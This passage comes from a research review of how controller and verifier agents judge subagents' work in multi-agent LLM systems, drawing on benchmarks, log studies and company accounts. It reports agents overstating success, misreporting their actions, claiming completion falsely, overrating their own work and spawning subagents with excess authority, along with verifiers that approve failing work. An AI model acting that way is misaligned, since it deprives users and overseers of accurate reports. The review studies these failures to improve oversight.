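The CAD study gives the cleanest comparison, because the same model played all the roles and the separate checker saw essentially the same measurements as the agents that checked their own work. The checker's approvals were no more reliable than the self-checking agents' claims. It also withheld approval from 11 of 96 correct parts, while the self-checking agents claimed success on all 121 of theirs. The team with the separate checker produced fewer correct parts partly because its coder often wrote code that produced no valid part. Rodrigues and colleagues suspect that the coder did worse because it received the checker's comments instead of the raw measurements.

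This suggests that putting a second agent in charge adds little when it has the same model and evidence as the first. More evidence might help, but only if the controller uses it. In *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the verifier saw the full requirements, while the worker saw only a summary. The verifiers still approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed a fixed set of tests, and they rejected fewer than 19% of those that passed.

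The verifier approved 49.4% of the bad work on which it gave a verdict. It gave no verdict in 942 other cases, and if those count as rejections, the share of bad work approved falls to 22.3%. Rejecting work that gets no verdict would make the system safer, but it would not make the verifier better at finding mistakes.

Many verifiers either approved work without looking at the evidence or repeated the worker's claim of completion without comparing it with the requirements. In a separate experiment with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. A better verifier might have been worth keeping, since Gemini 3 Flash was the weakest of the three verifiers and approved 77% of failing submissions, compared with 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

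A controller can do better by writing its own tests. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), an agent built a document service and wrote tests for it, but the tests never covered a rule that tied certain keys to a particular user. When the researchers planted an error in that rule, all of the builder's tests still passed, but an independent verifier found the error. The builder's original code had implemented the rule correctly, so the result shows a gap in its tests, not a failure to notice its own mistake.

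Having a different model review the work doesn't guarantee better judgement. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT reviewed 25 solutions by GPT and 25 by Gemini. Its AUROC was 0.55 on GPT's solutions and 0.39 on Gemini's. As a reviewer, Gemini did about equally well on both. The test doesn't show a benefit from using a different model, though the samples are too small to rule one out.

The studies differ in how much they can say about a separate controller:

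| Study | Who judges whether the work is complete | What the judge can examine | Compares a separate judge with the worker's own judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | The worker | Its own environment | No, there is no separate judge |
| Yin and colleagues; Bai and colleagues | The worker | The website | No, there is no separate judge |
| Kaddour and colleagues | A separate agent, usually on the same model | The code, without changing it | No, the workers give no estimates of their own |
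| Advani | Separate models | A record of the run | Only indirectly, by testing whether judges see through false claims |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | The worker or a separate checker | Measurements of the part | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues (*TeamBench*) | A separate verifier | Requirements and the worker's evidence | No, it compares teams with and without a verifier |

The 61% of errors that Luo's agents found in their own work is not comparable with the roughly 51% that *TeamBench* verifiers rejected, because the tasks, models and stages of the work all differ.

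A controller that correctly rejects a worker's claim to be done also has to give the worker useful feedback. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that models reviewing a finished program barely beat chance, so its experiments relied on a verifier with its own tests. When coding agents were told only that their work had failed, they repaired between a third and a half of their errors in one round. After up to eight rounds of the same feedback, more than 40% of GPT-5.6's and Kimi K3's errors remained. The paper recommends telling the agent what is wrong and sending the verdict directly to the subagent that did the work, not only to the agent that delegated it. In the rainfall case, a worker told that October is missing would know which file to open, but one told only "rejected" might add the same eleven figures again.

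## Tests of whether agents can judge progress during a task

A false success at the end of a long run can waste hours of work, so it is useful for a controller to judge earlier whether the task is going well. That can mean judging what stage the job has reached, whether the last step helped, or whether the run will end with the right result. Suppose a worker has read seven of the twelve monthly rainfall files. It could report that count correctly and still be heading for a wrong total, for example because the files are for the wrong year.

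### Which stage has the task reached?

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined 17 widely used frameworks for building agents. In 13 of them, whether a run continues depends on a signal from the model, such as a set phrase or a reply without a tool call.

To test how well models track their progress, researchers added an instruction to tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act but no changes made yet, some changes made but task unfinished, or task completed. Software determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and checking the resulting state. The state can't show whether an agent is gathering information or ready to act, so either tag counted as correct before the first change.

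Eleven models attempted the full set of 114 telecom tasks. Four of them almost never included a tag. The other seven got these shares right:

| Model | Before any change | Under way | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5% | about 16% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 96.4% | about 54% | 92.9% |
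| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

(GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra often wrapped their replies in a data format that the scoring program rejected. Their figures are for the replies without the wrapper. With it, GPT-6 Astra scores zero throughout.)

The very low figures in the middle column make the models look worse at judging progress than they are. For the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of wrong tags named an earlier stage, usually in tasks with several faults to repair. GPT-5.5 got every mid-task tag wrong in 41 of 48 runs on one group of tasks with several faults, compared with 6 of 16 runs on simpler tasks. An agent that has repaired one fault and is about to repair the next could reasonably call itself "ready to act", even though the tag's definition requires that nothing has changed yet.

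This confusion is harmless for a controller deciding whether to continue, because both tags mean that work remains. Reporting "completed" too early is the dangerous error, and even for the least accurate model it made up at most about 17% of mid-task reports.

The newest models have the opposite weakness and can fail to report that a task is complete. Among messages sent after completion, GPT-6 Astra never reported it when it had handed the customer over to a person (0 of 18) or when the customer had not yet indicated that the problem was solved (0 of 42). It reported completion in 87% of the other 75. It may be waiting for confirmation, which is sensible in customer service. A controller that relied on the tag would keep some finished runs going, but that does less harm than stopping an unfinished one.

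### Missing reports and wrong reports

In tau2-bench, the conversation determines when a report is due. Wang and colleagues therefore also built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios in which they could stop at a chosen stage and request the next reply. In one scenario, the agent has to move a meeting and then notify the participants. After it moves the meeting, it should report that something has changed but work remains.

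Seven models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, OpenAI and Alibaba gave that report correctly between 0% and 35% of the time, compared with 54% to 98% once the task was finished. In most failures, the model left out the tag or called the next tool instead of reporting first, rather than making a wrong judgement. Telling the models the correct stage barely helped, so these scores mainly measure how reliably they follow a reporting rule.

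A controller can often recover a missing report by asking for it. When models had omitted the tag reporting their stage, they answered a separate question about it correctly 98% of the time, although the right answer in that test was always "needs information". Asking again didn't correct wrong reports. In 820 cases where models had called an unfinished task complete, they repeated that answer every time. Removing the earlier tag from their input made almost no difference, so they weren't just trying to stay consistent with it.

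### Reports that change while the task stays the same

A further experiment compared two versions of a task left at the same unfinished point. In the first, the agent still had the tool for the remaining step and was responsible for doing that step. In the second, the tool was gone and a note in the tool result assigned the step to another system. Across nine models, the share of replies that falsely reported completion was 6.2% in the first version and 64.4% in the second.

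These models may have taken "completed" to mean that nothing remained for *them* to do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and it makes the result more relevant to hierarchies, where another agent usually has the next step. If one worker collects the rainfall figures and another adds them up, the first can say "completed" before there is a total. The controller needs to specify whether it is asking about the worker's part or the whole job.

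In a follow-up with eight models, removing the tool and reassigning the step each independently increased false completion reports. Removing the tool also made models report more often, and some of the extra reports were correct.

### Did the last step help?

A worker that reports its stage correctly may still not know whether its latest change was an improvement. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) asked an agent to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. A program simulated the visitors by calculating the number of signups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up button, page size, the number of steps to sign up and text length. The agent had no access to this program.

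In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and a gate accepted it or restored the previous version. Park and Choi compared three gates:

- The self-report gate accepted any real edit that the agent said would help.
- The judge was a stronger model that read the full files, the changes and its own past verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence, reject by default and watch for decorative additions that make a page heavier.
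- The outside gate accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

Each gate ran three times, with six cycles per run, for a total of 54 cycles. The site began with an average of 33.3 signups. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but signups fell or stayed the same in 56% of them.

| Gate | Bad changes accepted | Good changes accepted | Signups at the best point | Signups at the end |
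|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger judge | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside measure | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Because the agent always claimed success, the gate that relied on its claims accepted every change. In one of these runs, the first three changes shortened the sign-up process and rewrote the page, and signups rose from 33 to 104. The next three added social proof, an email box and a customer's testimonial. Each sounded like standard marketing advice, but each lowered signups, which ended at 91.

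### What the stronger judge couldn't know

The judge correctly flagged 60% of the bad changes and wrongly flagged about 38% of the good ones. The published rates imply that it saw only ten bad changes and eight good ones, so a judge that guessed could easily have done as well.

The judge's reasons were plausible. It accepted a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean improvement, but the heavier page lost 23 signups. It could have worked out the page's size from the files, but it couldn't learn how much size mattered to these visitors, because its record of past verdicts didn't include what happened to signups afterwards.

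One decision counted as the judge's mistake was arguably correct. The judge rejected removing an email verification step because that would attract unverified signups. The simulator counted every signup equally and scored the removal as a gain of seven. A real business might agree with the judge, so an outside measure can also mislead a controller if it measures the wrong thing.

Park and Choi point out that the outside gate's perfect score follows from its definition. A bad change is one that doesn't raise signups, and the gate accepts only changes that do. For the same reason, its final result always equals its best result. The experiment's informative findings are the error rates of the other two gates and, more tentatively, the higher number of signups under the outside gate. The outside gate's three runs ended at 130, 117 and 92, a spread too wide to be confident that it produces more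 signups.

The draft plan also defined a bad change differently, counting only changes with exactly zero effect. By that definition, all three gates have a perfect score, because every bad change they accepted did harm, so none would count as bad. The new definition makes more sense, but the test was a small pilot and its plan wasn't final.

The outside gate also returned the number of signups each change had gained or lost, which might have helped the agent choose better changes. When Park and Choi removed those numbers and returned only "accepted" or "rejected", the average final result was almost the same, at 110.0, so most of the benefit apparently came from blocking bad changes.

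### When the measure of success is visible

In a second task, the site had to meet five written requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three sign-up steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. With this list to check the files against, the judge now accepted every useful change and rejected every useless one. Half of the changes that the self-report gate accepted were still useless, because the gate never compared them with the list.

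Park and Choi conclude that the judge lacked access to the measure of success, not ability. The result supports this, but the second task was also much easier. Counting words and form fields needs little judgement, and the useless changes were harmless extras rather than plausible mistakes. A harder task with a visible measure would test the explanation better.

Real outside measures are rarely as convenient as the simulated signup count. Signups on a real site vary from day to day and may respond to a change weeks later. A gate that accepts only immediate gains would reject some good changes by chance, and it would also reject any change that lowers signups at first but makes a larger gain possible later.

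### Will this run succeed?

The coding agents in the previous section greatly overestimated their chances of success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict its own success more accurately. The agent worked on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and with every action it stated how confident it was that the attempt would succeed.

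During training, the agent attempted each task six times, and the final outcome of an attempt became the label for all of its steps. Besides a reward for success, each step earned a reward for its confidence c:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, the average reward is 0.84 for stating 20%, 0.80 for stating 0% and 0.75 for stating 50%. Hathidara trained with four versions of this reward, all with an extra term to stop the confidence values from bunching together.

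Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. It was 0.43 for a control that learned only to state its confidence in the right format. But much of the improvement came from the agent learning that success is rare, which doesn't help a controller decide which runs to stop. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

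Training also improved the agents' ability to tell early on whether an attempt would succeed. In the first three steps, the AUROC for separating successful from failed attempts rose with training from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of these steps where the agents were most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Over whole runs, however, the step number predicted success better than the agent's confidence did. A rule that rated success as less likely at each later step had an AUROC of at least 0.83 on the trained agents' runs, compared with between 0.74 and 0.80 for their confidence. Failed attempts tend to go on longer, so a controller can learn a lot from the number of turns alone.

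### Hard tasks and bad attempts

Most of the improvement came from recognising hard tasks. To separate this skill from the ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one, Hathidara compared attempts at the same task. Over the first three steps, the AUROC for that comparison was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, and no version clearly improved.

The agent can recognise a hard task from its description, before the environment has responded to any action. Before training, it gave a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks in one check. After training, its first-step confidence separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. Training also provides plenty of evidence about difficulty, because if all six attempts at a task fail, every step of all six lowers the agent's confidence in that task.

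Two attempts at the same task begin with the same description, so the agent has to tell them apart by what it does next. By the third step, the decisive mistake may not have happened yet, or it may have had no visible effect. There are also fewer examples to learn from, because only tasks with both successes and failures show what distinguishes the two. In the test of the untrained agent, only 20 of 128 tasks had both.

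The two skills help a controller with different decisions. If it can predict that a task is hard, it can choose a stronger worker before work begins. To decide whether to abandon a run and start again with the same worker, it has to judge whether this attempt is worse than the next one is likely to be, which it can't do from a forecast based only on the task.

In TextWorld, another set of text games, training raised the agent's AUROC for comparing attempts at the same task by 0.07 over the first three steps, but only to 0.51, about the same as chance. Each version in ALFWorld had only one training run, and a gain with a 14-billion-parameter model was small enough to be due to chance. A stronger model might notice more in its own attempts.

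### Asking "is progress being made?" at every turn

Magentic-One's progress ledger has entries for whether the team is repeating itself and whether it is making progress. An ordinary program can detect repetition by comparing the calls in the trace, for example when a worker requests the same page three times and gets the same error. OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, has a separate detector for stuck runs. As Wang and colleagues note, however, OpenHands also marks a run as finished when the model sends text without calling a tool, so a worker that pauses to comment halfway through may appear to be done.

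Checking for loops does not catch steady work on a false premise. The website agent's last three changes were all different, and it gave a sensible reason for each, so a controller would have found no loop while signups fell from 104 to 91.

None of these studies tests directly whether a controller notices repetition or a false premise, but two hypothetical rainfall runs show why the second should be harder:

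| What the controller checks | The worker keeps requesting a missing file | The worker reads the wrong year's files |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Stuck at nine files | Rises from one file to twelve |
| Last step | No new figure | A new monthly figure |
| Chance of success | Falls as the turns add up | High, because the task looks easy |
| What exposes the problem | Comparing the last few requests | Comparing the dates in the files with the user's request |

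For the worker with the wrong files, every sign of progress looks good until the controller checks the year. Asking about progress more often wouldn't help, because each answer would be based on the same mistake.

Noticing a lack of progress may not be enough either. Park and Choi also describe an agent that ran a real consumer website for 61 cycles over about six weeks. It evaluated 57 cycles and accepted them all, while signups, payments and other outside measures stayed at zero or flat. The agent eventually recognised the stagnation but carried on, because its rule counted any new analysis as success, including an analysis of the stagnation. Similarly, in the failed Magentic-One runs, the controller often detected a loop and then made a new plan based on the same mistaken belief.

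A controller can avoid some of these problems by reading progress from the environment. In a simulated test by Wang and colleagues, systems that stopped when the model's tag was missing or read "completed" finished 41% of tasks, and systems that handed control back whenever the model stopped calling tools finished 54%. A system in which software tracked the state of the task itself and prompted the agent to continue finished 81%, but only when the prompt included a line allowing the agent to use default values for missing details. Without that line, the system finished 41%. The software detected unfinished work in both cases, but the agent also needed instructions on how to proceed.

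## Reports from systems in use

Everyday work usually lacks the program or answer key that a benchmark uses to check results, so the evidence on failures comes from users who noticed something wrong, researchers who reviewed saved logs, and companies that describe their own systems. Most of it concerns an agent reporting to a person, who is in much the same position as a controller because both must decide whether to accept work they didn't watch.

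### 225 passing tests and the wrong branch

In one logged session, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. The pull request came from a contributor's fork, their own copy of the project. The agent merged the code, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request hadn't changed, because it followed a branch in the fork and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main project.

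The developer noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried pushing again under a different branch name, which made no difference. It eventually worked out that it was pushing to the wrong repository, pushed the merged code to the fork, and checked that the pull request pointed to it.

The case comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They call a claim *unfaithful* if the agent's own records contradict it or don't support it. Their source is SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions whose developers agreed to publish the logs. To find clear examples, they started from 1,221 passages that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted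 or corrected the error, and compared each claim with the record of the session. They could classify 339 claims:

| Problem | Share of claims | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent updated one form and reported that all changes were in place, but other controls on the page still worked the old way | Looking at every control |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent added four to-do files to six and reported 14 | Listing the files |
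| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent stated a possible cause of a fault as the established one | A test that isolates the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix "deployed and healthy" when the healthy service was running the older version | Checking which version is running |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims have two problems.)

### How common unfaithful claims are

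Yang and colleagues couldn't estimate how often errors happen from admitted errors alone, so they also sampled 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 reports that described work, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. One researcher labelled the reports and a second verified the labels, which is a weaker check than having two people label the reports independently.

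In customer-service benchmarks, about one completion claim in nine was false, but a long report has many more chances to contain a false statement. The published detection results imply that about one in five individual claims was unfaithful (484 of 2,356). Some of these were minor, such as a miscount of to-do files.

If a controller received five reports like these and the errors were independent, the chance that none contained an unfaithful claim would be about 10%. The real chance may be higher, because a worker's subtask is often smaller than a whole coding session.

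### True evidence for a false claim

The 225 tests did pass, which was evidence that the merged code worked. But the developer also needed the code to be in the pull request, and no test checked that. In another session, a plugin passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the next attempt.

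A controller that asks its workers for evidence could still miss this kind of failure. The request makes it harder for a worker to claim a test that nobody ran, but here the worker would have sent 225 genuine test passes. The controller also has to check that the evidence is about the same thing as the claim, and the report may not contain enough information to do that. For the pull request, the controller could have found the answer by looking at its page, without reading the trace.

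Yang and colleagues recommend that a report name the version it concerns, the conditions of each check, the supporting record and whatever remains unchecked. The plugin's report would then mention the mock client and the fact that nobody had tried the real program. If the report on the pull request had named the repository, a reader could have compared it with the fork. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether such reports change what readers do.

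A controller can also introduce an error by dropping warranted caution from a result it receives. In a session about silent audio playback, an agent delegated an assessment, which suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. The agent then told the user as fact that the component's output carried no sound. A later workaround succeeded by bypassing the whole processing chain, so it didn't show which part had failed.

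### Checking a report against the record

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to break a report into claims and check each one against the record of the work. They compared it with a baseline in which the same model received the same reports and records, but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

| | Unfaithful claims flagged (hit rate) | Faithful claims flagged (false-alarm rate) |
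|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 4.2% |
| FaithDetector | 87% | 2.2% |

These rates are much better than those of the model judges that Advani tested on customer-service runs, but FaithDetector's task is easier. It only has to decide whether the record supports a claim, not whether the agent's task succeeded, and the evaluation left out claims that the record couldn't settle. The researchers also gave the detector their own list of error types, so it may have done well partly by learning their definitions. They didn't tell the baseline to check the report claim by claim, and they counted any claim it didn't mention as accepted.

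Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from its strictness. One agent reported that installing some packages had created a particular file. The file hadn't existed before and the installation had succeeded, so the researchers accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent never looked for the file afterwards.

A controller that reads only reports can't make this comparison, but a separate detector could read each trace and send the controller only the claims that fail. The detector would catch the wrong repository if the record showed where the pull request came from. It would probably still miss October if the folder listing had left the file out.

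### Who finds the errors

Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate self-reporting by the agent featured in 22.6% of these episodes. That share grew over time, although developers' objections per user message fell.

Only 9.3% of the episodes had a visible resolution. Of these resolutions, 91.5% came after the developer pushed back, and 3.0% came from the agent correcting itself. The 3.0% figure may understate how often agents catch their own errors, because an episode counted only if the developer objected. The data therefore mostly exclude mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained.

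In Yang's cases, dealing with a claim the user disputed took a median of three further user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. The averages were higher, at 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions. Part of that gap is presumably annoyance that the software still didn't work, which an honest report wouldn't have prevented.

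### What a sample of complaints can show

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, many of them about coding. It found 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 posts, which they sorted into 23 categories. These six have most to do with checking, stopping and delegation:

| What the agent did | Reports | Share of failures |
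|---|---|---|
| Ran on without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Misreported its own actions | 679 | 10.3% |
| Stopped before the task was complete | 301 | 4.5% |
| Passed a check but missed its purpose | 127 | 1.9% |
| Created needless subagents or gave them too much authority | 42 | 0.6% |
| Rated its own work too generously | 33 | 0.5% |

One agent reported that it had changed all 15 files, but a user discovered that it had left one unchanged. Another user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

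Complaints like these are good evidence that a failure happens, but poor evidence of how often. The search missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample. More importantly, users don't complain about errors they don't notice. The 33 complaints about agents overrating their own work don't show that this is rare, because users have to check the work before they can dispute the agent's assessment of it.

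Mittal and colleagues therefore surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether they had experienced that kind of failure. Their answers did not correlate with the Reddit counts (a rank correlation of 0.03), though the survey is rough too, with only 14 to 17 people per category. Respondents tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing). Misreported actions and unauthorised delegation were both in the serious, hard-to-notice group.

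The survey partly shares the problem with the posts, because people can report only the failures they noticed. Respondents reported less experience with the kinds of failure they considered hard to notice, perhaps because those failures are rare or because they usually go unnoticed.

None of the 23 categories specifically covers a controller accepting a worker's bad result. Users see only the top agent, so a mistake made by an agent below it looks like the top agent's own.

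### What developers say about their own hierarchies

The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent plans the research and typically starts three to five subagents in parallel. When they return their findings, it decides whether to request more research. Anthropic is describing the behaviour and performance of its own product.

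Many of the early errors began with the lead agent, which created as many as 50 subagents for simple queries. When it gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic responded by making the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear boundaries. Checking the findings for accuracy wouldn't have exposed the problem, as with other faulty instructions.

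Anthropic also warns that errors compound, since one failed step can send an agent down a completely different path. It added several safeguards:

- The software retries failed operations and saves checkpoints, so a run can resume after an error instead of starting again.
- It tells an agent when a tool is failing. Anthropic says that letting the agent adapt "works surprisingly well".
- Subagents can save their output to files and pass the lead agent a reference, which avoids losing information as the lead agent retells it.
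- A separate citation agent goes through the finished report and finds the passage in the sources that supports each claim.

The second safeguard deals with obvious failures. The last safeguard could expose an invented fact, but Anthropic doesn't report how often it does. Human testers found a less obvious problem that automated evaluation had missed, which was that the agents preferred web pages written to rank well in searches over more authoritative sources. Anthropic added advice on source quality to the prompts and says this helped.

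On Anthropic's internal research test, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems use nearly four times as many tokens as single agents, and attributes their success mainly to this extra token use. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, came from the lead agent rejecting poor findings rather than from more searching.

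A 2026 post by an Anthropic engineer describes a design with more explicit checking: a planner writes the specification for an application, a generator builds it and an evaluator grades it. According to OE Global's *Anthropic details multi-agent harness for long-running applications*, agents consistently overrated their own mediocre work, so the engineer used a separate evaluator tuned to be sceptical. This account is also self-reported, and it describes an experiment, not a product with customers. In the computer-aided design study, the separate checker did no better than agents that checked themselves, but it saw essentially the same measurements as they did. The Anthropic evaluator operates the running application, so some of its advantage may come from better evidence.

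Other developers have had less success with extra levels. A DoorDash engineer who experimented with teams of agents writes that they mostly produced "expensive AI slop". The engineer switched to a loop of research, planning and implementation, run by a state machine (a program with fixed rules for moving from one stage to the next). ZenML's *Engineering Reliable Multi-Agent LLM Systems by Starting Simple* (2026), a vendor's summary, reports that Anthropic advises companies to begin with one good agent, find out where it fails, and add others only when there is a demonstrated need.

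### The missing catch rate

None of these studies or company accounts gives the rate at which a deployed controller catches its workers' errors. The log studies weren't designed to measure it. Tang and colleagues merged subagents' output into the turns of the agent above them, and Yang and colleagues left the study of what subagents report to an orchestrator for future work. Anthropic describes what its lead agent does with findings, but not how many faulty ones it accepts.

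Someone with access to the traces could measure how well a controller detects failed work. They would take a random sample of workers' reports, check the claims against the records and, where possible, the environment, and count how many faulty and sound reports the controller accepted. Yang and colleagues have already shown that people can do most of the sampling and checking for several hundred reports. The companies that run these systems have the necessary records, but privacy limits what they can look at. Anthropic says it monitors its agents' decision patterns but not the contents of individual conversations. That could show how often a lead agent asks for more work, but not whether the work it accepted was correct.
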